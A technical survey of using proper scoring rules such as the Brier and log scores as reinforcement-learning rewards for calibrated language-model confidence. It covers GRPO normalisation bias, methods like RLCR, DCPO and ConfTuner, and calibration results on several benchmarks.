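# Proper scoring rules as rewards for calibrated and effortful language-model answers

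## What a proper scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what then happened. The rule is proper if forecasters score highest, on average, by stating the probability they believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950 for weather forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that such rules grew during the 1970s into a general way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. Researchers now use the same formulas to train language models. The model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right, and the formula converts that probability into a reward. Many scoring rules are proper, but they differ in how much they penalize each kind of dishonesty.

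### Paying only for correct answers

The usual way of training a model to reason leaves the number out. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response to a question, a program assigns the response a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes well-rewarded responses more likely. This repeats over thousands of questions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs an exact checker, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) names final answers in mathematics and unit tests in code as the two places where developers have one.

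Many developers carry out the update with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, often eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as its value relative to the other responses to the same prompt. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the question contributes no update at that step, as *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) points out. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO,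 and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the disagreement within the group sets the size of the update. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who describe the GRPO formula in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticise the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it.

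A correctness reward does not penalise wrong guesses. If a model's best guess has one chance in ten of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours the guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, observed that the reward does not distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or an abstention from a mistake. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise treats the incentive to guess as a key limitation of the method.

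A correctness reward also gives no credit for expressing doubt. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) write this reward as the pair (1, 0), the values for a right and a wrong answer, neither of which depends on the model's confidence. If a developer asks the model to add a confidence figure, 0.2 and 0.99 receive the same reward, and eight right answers with eight different figures produce no update. The reward therefore does not push the figure towards the truth. It does not favour high figures either, but Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that models trained this way become excessively confident in wrong answers. That overconfidence must therefore be a side effect of the training.

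### Strictly proper rules

A reward for honest doubt has to depend on the stated confidence, q, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model writes down for its own answer being correct. The success probability, p, is the actual chance that the answer is correct, given what the model can tell about the question. Any given answer is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain which. One can think of p as the share of questions the model gets right among all those on which its evidence is equally good.

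Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let S(q, y) be the score. A model that states q when the truth is p has the expected score

p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0).

The rule is strictly proper if, for every p, this expression has its only maximum at q = p. If q = p always reaches the maximum but other reports can tie with it, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. A rule that gives the same score for every report is proper in this weaker sense. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses "proper" to mean strictly proper.

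The payment rule that most people would try first, q if the answer is right and 1 − q if it is wrong, is not proper. If p = 0.7, the honest report earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a report of 1 earns an average of 0.7. Neyman gives the same kind of example, with a weather forecaster who does better by announcing that sunshine is certain. The payment rule is equivalent to a penalty equal to the distance between q and y. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) found in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* that, among powers of that distance, only the square gives a proper rule.

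The square, with a minus sign, is the Brier score. Two other strictly proper rules appear often, the log score and the spherical score. Their signs need some care. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat a score as a reward, so that higher is better, whereas most of the recent literature, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, treats it as a loss. Damani and colleagues print their list of scores as losses. As rewards, the three rules are:

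| Rule | Score if right | Score if wrong | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −1 to 0 |
| Log | ln q | ln(1 − q) | no lower bound, up to 0 |
| Spherical | q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0 to 1 |

Now let the model have a success probability of 0.7 and consider what it earns on average from four different reports.

| Stated confidence | Brier | Log | Spherical |
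|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.210 | −0.611 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.765 | 0.729 |
| 0.99 | −0.294 | −1.389 | 0.703 |

The honest report has the best expected score in every column. Stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 worsens the expected score by 0.04 under the Brier score, about 0.154 under the log score and about 0.033 under the spherical score. Multiplying any of these rules by a positive constant leaves honesty the best policy, so these figures alone don't show that the log score is four times as strict as the Brier score. Comparisons within a column are more informative. Under the Brier score, overstating by 0.2 and understating by 0.2 carry the same penalty. Under the log score, the penalty for overstating is nearly twice as large as the penalty for understating, while under the spherical score the penalty for understating is larger.

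The rules differ more as the report approaches 1. Moving the report from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the Brier loss and multiplies the log loss by five. A report of exactly 1 has an expected log score of minus infinity, because there is a 30% chance that the answer is wrong and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Training can't use an infinite penalty, so *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on forecasts of news events, clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. The worst valid forecast then scored about −6.9.

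### Why every proper rule comes from a convex curve

All three formulas can be derived from one kind of graph, with the true success probability p on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected score on the vertical axis. For a fixed report, say 0.9, the expected score is a straight line, because it is an average of two fixed numbers with weights p and 1 − p. The height of the line is the score for a right answer at p = 1, where the answer is certain to be right, and the score for a wrong answer at p = 0.

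Every report has a line of this kind. If a forecaster believes p and reports it, their expected score is the height at p of the line for that report, and strict propriety means that every other line is lower there. The curve of honest scores, V(p), is therefore the upper edge of the whole family of lines and touches each line once. The upper edge of a family of straight lines can only bend upwards, so V is convex.

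The construction also works backwards. Take any smooth, strictly convex curve, draw the tangent at q, and read off its height at the two edges of the graph:

S(q, 1) = V(q) + (1 − q) V′(q)

S(q, 0) = V(q) − q V′(q)

These two heights form a strictly proper rule. McCarthy published a characterisation of this kind for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Savage published another in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous and much more general proof.

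For the Brier score, the curve is V(p) = −p(1 − p), which falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.5 and rises back to 0 at p = 1. At q = 0.9, the curve has height −0.09 and slope 0.8. The tangent there reaches −0.01 at p = 1 and −0.81 at p = 0, which are the Brier scores of a right and a wrong answer stated at 0.9. At p = 0.7, the tangent has height −0.25 and the curve has height −0.21. The gap of 0.04 is the loss in the worked example.

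The loss from misstatement is always this vertical gap between the curve and the tangent, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it equals (q − p)². For the log score the curve is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon's entropy, and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Neyman also interprets the gap as the value, in expected score, of new information that moves a forecaster's belief from q to p. The curve therefore determines both how much expected score a forecaster loses by misreporting and how much they gain by learning more.

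Under all three rules, a forecaster who is sure that the event will not happen expects as good a score as one who is sure that it will. This is harmless in weather forecasting because the forecaster has no influence on the rain. But a language model chooses the answer and then states its confidence in it, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get a perfect score. Developers therefore use a joint reward that combines the scoring rule with a reward for correctness.

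### The curvature weight

Adding a straight line to V changes the scores for right and wrong answers by fixed amounts that do not depend on the report, so it does not affect the incentive to be honest. Apart from such constants, proper rules differ only in how sharply V bends at each point. The curvature weight, w(q) = V″(q), measures this bend as the second derivative of V.

If a model raises its stated confidence q slightly, its score for a right answer rises at the rate (1 − q) w(q), and its score for a wrong answer falls at the rate q w(q). At q = 0.9 these rates are 0.1 w and 0.9 w, so a slight increase breaks even on average exactly when the answer has a 90% chance of being right. The ratio of gain to loss at a given q is the same under every smooth proper rule, so the designer can choose only the weight w(q).

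For the Brier score, that factor is constant at 2. For the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a confidence of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. For the spherical score it is 1/(q² + (1 − q)²)^(3/2), which peaks at about 2.8 at a confidence of 0.5 and falls to 1 at 0 and 1. (Constants vary between papers. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared error over both outcomes, which doubles the Brier weight, while Buja and colleagues scale it to 1.) A small misstatement of size d lowers the expected score by about ½ w(p) d². A larger one lowers it by the integral of (t − p) w(t) from the true probability p to the reported one. The columns in the worked example are lopsided because the log and spherical weights change with confidence. The log weight more than doubles from 0.7 to 0.9 and declines a little from 0.7 to 0.5, while the spherical weight falls toward 0.9 and rises toward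 0.5.

Buja and colleagues explain the weight w(c) through a user who acts on an answer only if its stated confidence exceeds a threshold c. The user loses c by acting on a wrong answer and 1 − c by ignoring a right one. Penalising the model by the user's loss gives a proper rule, but not a strictly proper one, because any report on the correct side of the threshold does equally well. Buja and colleagues show that proper rules in general are mixtures of these single-threshold rules, and w(c) is the share of the mixture on threshold c. The Brier score spreads its weight evenly over all thresholds, while the log score concentrates it on extreme ones, such as 99% confidence. If all the weight is on one threshold, the curve is V-shaped, with a single kink. Such rules matter when the aim is to motivate a forecaster to put in effort.

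A designer can thus start from the decisions that matter and work back to a rule. Buja and colleagues propose a family of rules for this purpose, with weights proportional to q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 0 gives the log score, setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, and large equal values concentrate the weight around 0.5. Turtel and colleagues included two rules from this family among their five training rewards. Beta(8,8) is most sensitive near 0.5, and Beta(2,8) is most sensitive at low probabilities.

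The choice of weight would not change what a forecaster reports if it always reports the truth. But a model frequently misstates its chances of being right during training, and the weight determines how much each of those errors lowers its expected score.

### Calibration and discrimination

A scoring rule grades one answer at a time. To describe a model's confidence over a whole test, researchers usually report two further measures.

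Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers: of the answers that a model marks 0.8, about 80% should be right. The common yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages over the bins in proportion to the number of answers in each:

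ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number. The ideal value is zero. Damani et al. and Turtel et al. both use ten bins.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, and uninformative confidence gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a calibrated model that halved all of them would keep the same AUROC but would no longer be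 calibrated.

A model can also be calibrated without helping a reader tell which answers to trust. Suppose a model answers 90% of 500 easy questions and 30% of 500 hard ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 60%. If it writes 0.6 beside every answer, its ECE is zero, since all its answers fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy agree, but its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead writes 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.3 on the hard ones, its ECE is still zero and its AUROC is about 0.81. The constant 0.6 is like a weather forecast that merely repeats the historical record for the season. Gneiting and Raftery note that such a forecast is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, their term for how concentrated a forecast is.

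Unlike the ECE, a proper score distinguishes these two models. The average Brier score is −0.24 for the constant report and −0.15 for the informative one. This is a good reason to train on a proper score and keep the ECE for diagnosis, always alongside the AUROC.

By both measures, a model trained only for correctness can still report its confidence poorly. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a plain correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked for its confidence only at evaluation. The trained model got 63.0% of the answers right, with an ECE of 0.37, an average squared gap between confidence and outcome of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported a confidence of 1 for every answer would get the same three scores. The original model already had this problem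 on HotpotQA, with 39.7% of answers right, an ECE of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.54. The ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose closer to the model's excessive confidence. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

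## From the incentive to the training update

A strictly proper rule makes honest confidence the best policy, but it does not ensure that training reaches that policy. The training algorithm has only the scores of a few sampled responses, not the model's expected score. How it converts those scores into advantages and which words it adjusts can each undo the scoring rule's incentive.

### One update, step by step

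For example, a model forecasts an event with a true probability of 0.7. It writes four responses, which state probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Once the outcome is known, a program computes each response's Brier score and subtracts the group's mean. The second and third columns below give the resulting advantages for the two possible outcomes. The fourth column averages them, weighting the outcomes by 0.7 and 0.3. The last column gives the same average when GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

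| Stated probability | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average, centred only | Average, centred and divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 0.38 |

A single update favours 0.9 if the event happens and 0.6 if it does not. The honest report of 0.7 scores best only on average over many such questions, and by a small margin.

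Dividing by the standard deviation removes that margin. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it does not. Dividing by these values puts both cases on the same scale, which roughly triples the relative weight of the case in which the event happens. The report of 0.9 then has the largest average advantage, and the honest report has a slightly negative one. The average advantages in this group now favour the same reports as a proper score would if the event had a probability of 0.87.

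The effect has a simple general form when the reports in a large group lie close together around some value m. As the curvature weight w shows, a slightly higher report gains score at the rate (1 − m) w(m) if the event happens and loses it at the rate m w(m) if it does not. With centring only, the average push on the report is

p (1 − m) w(m) − (1 − p) m w(m) = (p − m) w(m),

which is zero at m = p. But the standard deviations of the scores are proportional to the same two rates, so division cancels them and leaves a push proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This no longer depends on m. The report climbs towards 1 whenever p is above 0.5 and falls towards 0 whenever p is below it. That is also how a forecaster responds to the improper payment of q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one. Since w has dropped out, no choice of smooth proper rule repairs the problem.

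### Overconfidence on random outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this pattern in experiments. They first simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes", and trained a minimal model to pick one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The reward was the log score. Under GRPO, the model learned to state 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.75 in both cases, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the failure.

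Their second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real laboratory data. The model stated the probability that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in human cells. GRPO produced an ECE of 0.292, compared with 0.036 without the division, and a slightly lower AUROC (0.69 compared with 0.72). The GRPO model's reward on validation data began to fall early in the run, even though training should raise it.

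Two other algorithms gave calibrated models in both experiments. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline, while REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the mean score of the other responses in the group. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec also varied the clipping that PPO and GRPO apply to large updates and found no effect on calibration, which leaves the division by the standard deviation as the cause.

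They trained only with the log score. For the Brier score, they computed the advantages without training a model and found the same bias. They conjectured that the bias extends to strictly proper rules in general, and the calculation above supports this for tight groups.

In these experiments, every response in a group is scored against the same outcome. When a model answers questions, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, and all their scores are divided by the same standard deviation. In a large group, this division mainly changes how much that question counts relative to others. However, a model typically repeats a confident error across the group. When all eight responses give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, and the problem is as severe as in these experiments.

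### Why later work keeps only the centring

Subtracting the group's mean does almost no harm. Bereket and Leskovec proved that for a group of G responses, the centred advantage equals the true advantage times (G − 1)/G on average. The factor is below 1 because the mean includes each response's own score. With four responses it is 3/4. The factor is the same for every report, so it doesn't change which report does best.

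*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, extends the result to questions with more than two outcomes. Centring preserves the direction of the update, but division preserves the honest target only if the scores have the same spread under every outcome. Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason when they compared scoring rules. The *AlphaBet* proof covers the update to the forecast for fixed evidence, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent that also gathers the evidence will be calibrated.

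Centring has its own weakness when a developer discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the average success rate in the remaining groups is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. For example, with eight responses per group and a success probability of 0.1, the remaining groups have an average success rate of about 0.18. Under a scoring rule, discarding groups also loses information, because eight right answers with different stated confidences receive different scores.

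Turtel and colleagues also dropped a second common ingredient, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's distribution over outputs and the starting model's. If it applies only to the choice of report, the best policy is no longer a single honest number. It is a distribution:

π\*(q) ∝ π₀(q) exp(S̄(q) / β),

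where π₀(q) is the starting model's probability of writing q, and S̄(q) is the expected score of that report. Suppose the truth is 0.7, and the starting model writes 0.95 nine times in ten and 0.7 the tenth time. Under the Brier score with β = 0.04, the optimal policy still writes 0.95 about 65% of the time. With β = 0.001, the value in the gene experiment, it almost never does. Even then, a report that is off by 0.02 keeps two-thirds of its weight relative to the honest one. A small penalty therefore blurs the report, and a large one preserves the overconfidence that the developer wanted to remove.

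### Training the probability of an option

So far, the model has written its confidence as a number. A model that picks from a list of options also has an implicit confidence in each option, which is the probability that it generates that option. A correctness reward drives the probability of the most likely option to 1, but a small change to the reward prevents this.

Let q_a be the model's probability for option a, and let c_a be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model samples an option and receives the reward c_a − q_a, which is correctness minus the probability it gave to its own choice. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, moves the parameters along the reward times ∇log q_a, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Averaging over the options that the model might sample gives

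Σ q_a (c_a − q_a) ∇log q_a = Σ (c_a − q_a) ∇q_a = −½ ∇ Σ (q_a − c_a)².

The first step uses the identity q_a ∇log q_a = ∇q_a, and the second uses the chain rule. The last sum is the Brier penalty over all options, so the average update is exactly half the gradient of the negative Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and credits the observation to the developer of an open-source decision model.

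Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.9 and option B a probability of 0.1, but A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Choosing A gives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and choosing B gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training moves probability from A to B until A reaches 0.7.

The identity holds only because the update treats the reward as a fixed number, even though the reward depends on the model's own probabilities. The same formula is not proper as a payment to a forecaster, because a forecaster maximising average pay would choose a probability of 0.6 for A. The calibration comes from the form of the update, so analysing the reward alone would give the wrong answer.

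### Which tokens receive the signal

GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. Under a joint reward that subtracts the Brier score from correctness, a right answer gets a reward of 0.36 if its stated confidence is 0.2 and 0.99 if it is 0.9. If both responses are in the same group, the first can get a negative advantage. The update then makes its reasoning less likely, even though its only fault was the low confidence.

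Ma and colleagues argue that this conflict is systematic. They assume that a model's more confident responses are more often right. If the model is overconfident overall, the calibration signal shifts probability away from confident responses, which also lowers accuracy. They prove that the accuracy and calibration gradients then point in opposing directions. But a model's stated confidence can also change while its reasoning stays the same, and their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), relies on this. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. DCPO applies the correctness advantage only to the tokens before the marker and the calibration advantage only to the tokens after it, which also keeps the calibration signal from directly rewarding deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0. The separation is incomplete because the same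 parameters produce both parts.

Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics problems with DCPO, reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 over five benchmarks. Removing the separation and keeping the rest lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised the ECE to 0.258. RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, applies a joint reward to the whole response and reached 56.5% and 0.139. Both unseparated methods scored about four points lower in accuracy than DCPO, which supports the claim of a conflict. The evidence on calibration is weaker, since RLCR came close to DCPO's ECE without any separation.

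DCPO's calibration reward also has a theoretical flaw. The reward is minus the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target that blends the response's own correctness with its group's success rate. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training reaches the honest optimum under a strictly proper rule, but absolute distance is not strictly proper. Suppose the target weights the two parts equally, the group is large, the success rate is 0.7 and the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, and reporting 0.85 minimizes the average distance. Squared distance would bring the optimum back to 0.7. DCPO also keeps the division by the standard deviation, yet its results are good, so neither departure from theory ruins calibration in every setting.

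A reward for the whole response has another limitation when a model expresses confidence through the probability of its answer token, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. On a set of commonsense questions, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of responses, so there were almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different answer, the models switched to that answer in more than 92% of cases, again with a probability near 1. The answer token therefore reflects the conclusion of the reasoning and contains little information about whether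 that conclusion is right.

Their remedy excludes the answer token from the GRPO update and trains it with a separate cross-entropy loss, which is the log score applied to a target distribution. After a right answer, the target puts all probability on that answer. After a wrong one, it spreads probability evenly over the options. For Qwen3-8B on the commonsense questions, this lowered the ECE from 14.8 to 10.6 percentage points but also lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 82.4%. Some overconfidence remains because of the targets themselves. With two options and a success probability of 0.7, the average target for the chosen option is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is higher than 0.7.

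Some methods need the opposite mask. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains without correct labels and bases the reward on statistics of the sampled answers. A model can raise this reward by making common answers more likely regardless of the question, so the method blocks the gradient on the answer tokens and updates the reasoning. In each case, the useful mask blocks the gradient on the tokens through which the model could raise its reward without doing the task better.

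### Noisy outcomes

Forecasts of random events add another difficulty, because each outcome is a single draw from the probability that the model should learn. Under the Brier score, one outcome y pushes a reported probability q by 2(y − q). If the true probability is 0.7 and the model reports 0.6, the average push is 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.92. Averaging over about 21 independent outcomes reduces the standard error to 0.2, the same size as the average push.

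Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied this problem by having a model forecast the winners of American football games during play. Training on the result of the game worsened calibration. They attribute this to noise in the result and to updates that were aimed at the final probability but also made the model's written reasoning incoherent. To reduce the noise, their reward compares the forecast with how often teams in similar situations won in the past. To avoid damaging the reasoning, they either had the model forecast without reasoning or masked the gradient on the reasoning tokens. A model with seven billion parameters that forecast without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market. With the mask, the model's forecast still followed from its reasoning.

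Noise alone can't explain the failure of the original reward. It doesn't bias the Brier score, because scoring against an outcome instead of the true probability lowers the expected score by p(1 − p) regardless of the reported probability. Bereket and Leskovec also trained on single outcomes, as did Turtel and colleagues, and both groups obtained well-calibrated forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec point out that targets like averages of past outcomes require good probability estimates in advance and limit the model's chance to learn finer distinctions. The football results are consistent with that concern, since a simple statistical table reached the same Brier score as the trained model.

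The group success rate in DCPO is another such average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the group size. Averaging reduces noise but gives every answer to a question the same target, whether the answer is right or wrong. When Ma and colleagues used only the group rate, the ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.209.

### Supervised training on a scoring rule

Where a program can grade the answer and only the confidence needs training, a developer can apply the scoring rule directly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, restrict the confidence to a fixed set of levels, either 0 to 100 or 0 to 9. The model writes an answer and a program checks it. The method then reads off π_i, the model's probability of writing level i next, for every level at once, and minimises

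Σ π_i (y − i/N)²,

where N is the highest level and y is 1 if the answer is right. They proved that the optimum puts all probability on the level closest to the true chance of being right.

A model needs only a few confidence levels to score well. Rounding to the nearest of ten evenly spaced levels worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.0031, and with 101 levels by at most 0.000025. The scoring rule affects where the model should switch between levels. Under the Brier score, it should switch from 0.9 to 0.99 when the true probability passes the midpoint, 0.945. Under the log score, it should switch at about 0.960, because that rule penalizes a wrong answer at 0.99 so heavily.

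The loss in *ConfTuner* equals the average Brier penalty of a model that samples its confidence from the distribution π. For a given answer, the gradient of this loss is therefore the same as the expected policy gradient on the confidence token. Reinforcement learning estimates this gradient from a few samples, whereas the supervised method computes it exactly. Both methods are slow to raise the probability of a confidence level that the model almost never writes, because a level's influence on the gradient is proportional to its current probability.

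Li and colleagues trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on HotpotQA. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets, the expected calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen. Qwen's error remained high, so an exact gradient evidently does not guarantee good calibration either.

The supervised approach is even simpler when the options are known in advance and every training example has a correct label. Antunes and colleagues train a classifier for court documents on the sum of a log and a quadratic score, and argue that this reaches the same optimum as the half-Brier reward without the sampling noise. Their classifier had an ECE of 0.011 on 9,092 test documents, though the labels came from another language model. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, use the same kind of loss for a model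 that applies its layers repeatedly before it chooses an option. Their main model had an ECE of 0.093 on a much more varied test, with more than half of the questions from sources absent from its training data.

Reinforcement learning is needed when the developer observes only the result of the action taken. For example, a court office that sends a document to one department learns whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the office doesn't learn which one was. The half-Brier reward works with this feedback, while a supervised loss over all options needs the correct label.

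Developers more often use reinforcement learning because the text before the confidence has to improve as well. They can't differentiate a score through sampled words, and most datasets contain no model reasoning to imitate. Yaldiz and colleagues found that supervised training on the answer token alone gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 6.0 percentage points on the commonsense questions, against 14.8 for GRPO with a correctness reward. But GRPO, which also trained the reasoning, was more accurate by about three points on average across their models and datasets. A developer who needs both calibration and accuracy can train the reasoning by reinforcement and apply an exact scoring-rule loss to the confidence.

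## How well calibrated the trained models are

Scoring-rule rewards have made small language models much better calibrated on questions like those in their training data, but the improvement carries over only partly to other subjects. Discrimination has often improved less than calibration, so a very low ECE can make a model look better than it is.

### RLCR on its own ground

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses a joint reward of correctness minus the Brier penalty. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong with them, then a confidence. Damani and colleagues trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence it needed.

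On 1,000 test questions with all the evidence present, the RLCR version of Qwen2.5-7B got 62.1% right and the version trained only for correctness got 63.0%, with a margin of error of about three points. The RLCR version had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other version, and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50. A second pair of models, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, had almost equal accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%) on three mathematics tests. In that pair, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the other model, and an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.47.

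An ECE of 0.03 is close to perfect, but an AUROC of 0.69 is modest. A model that gave every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 0.62 would have an average squared gap between confidence and correctness of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The correctness-trained model averaged 0.37 and the RLCR model 0.21. Most of that improvement could therefore have come from lowering every confidence to 0.62, and only about 0.03 of it required distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

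Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment on two other models, with smaller gains. For OLMo-2-7B, the ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 and the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.58, but the average squared gap was 0.24, no better than that of a constant report. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58, and the average squared gap was 0.28, worse than that of a constant report. Both models' accuracy stayed within a point of that of their correctness-trained versions.

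The weak Qwen3 result may be due to the range of confidences that the model writes before training, because GRPO learns only from the values that the model samples (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). Damani and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one of their mathematics experiments suggests that the starting point matters. When they first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with more specific analyses by DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC after reinforcement learning was 0.78 instead of 0.67, and the ECE was 0.08 instead of 0.10.

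The extra step also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

### Questions from other subjects

The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an average ECE of 0.21 on six other datasets, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-trained model. The mathematics-trained RLCR model averaged 0.25 on five other datasets, compared with 0.49. These are large improvements, but an average error of 20 to 25 percentage points is still too large for a reader to take the stated confidence literally. OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B ended at similar levels, 0.20 and 0.17.

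The averages conceal a pattern, which appears when the six datasets are in order of accuracy:

| Dataset | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
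| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

RLCR's calibration error is smallest on TriviaQA, where accuracy is close to that on HotpotQA, and grows as accuracy gets lower or higher. The model is overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA. If the error on each of these datasets is all in one direction, average confidence rises only from about 0.46 on SimpleQA to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, while accuracy rises from 12% to 91%. The model has learned a typical level of confidence and adjusts it too little.

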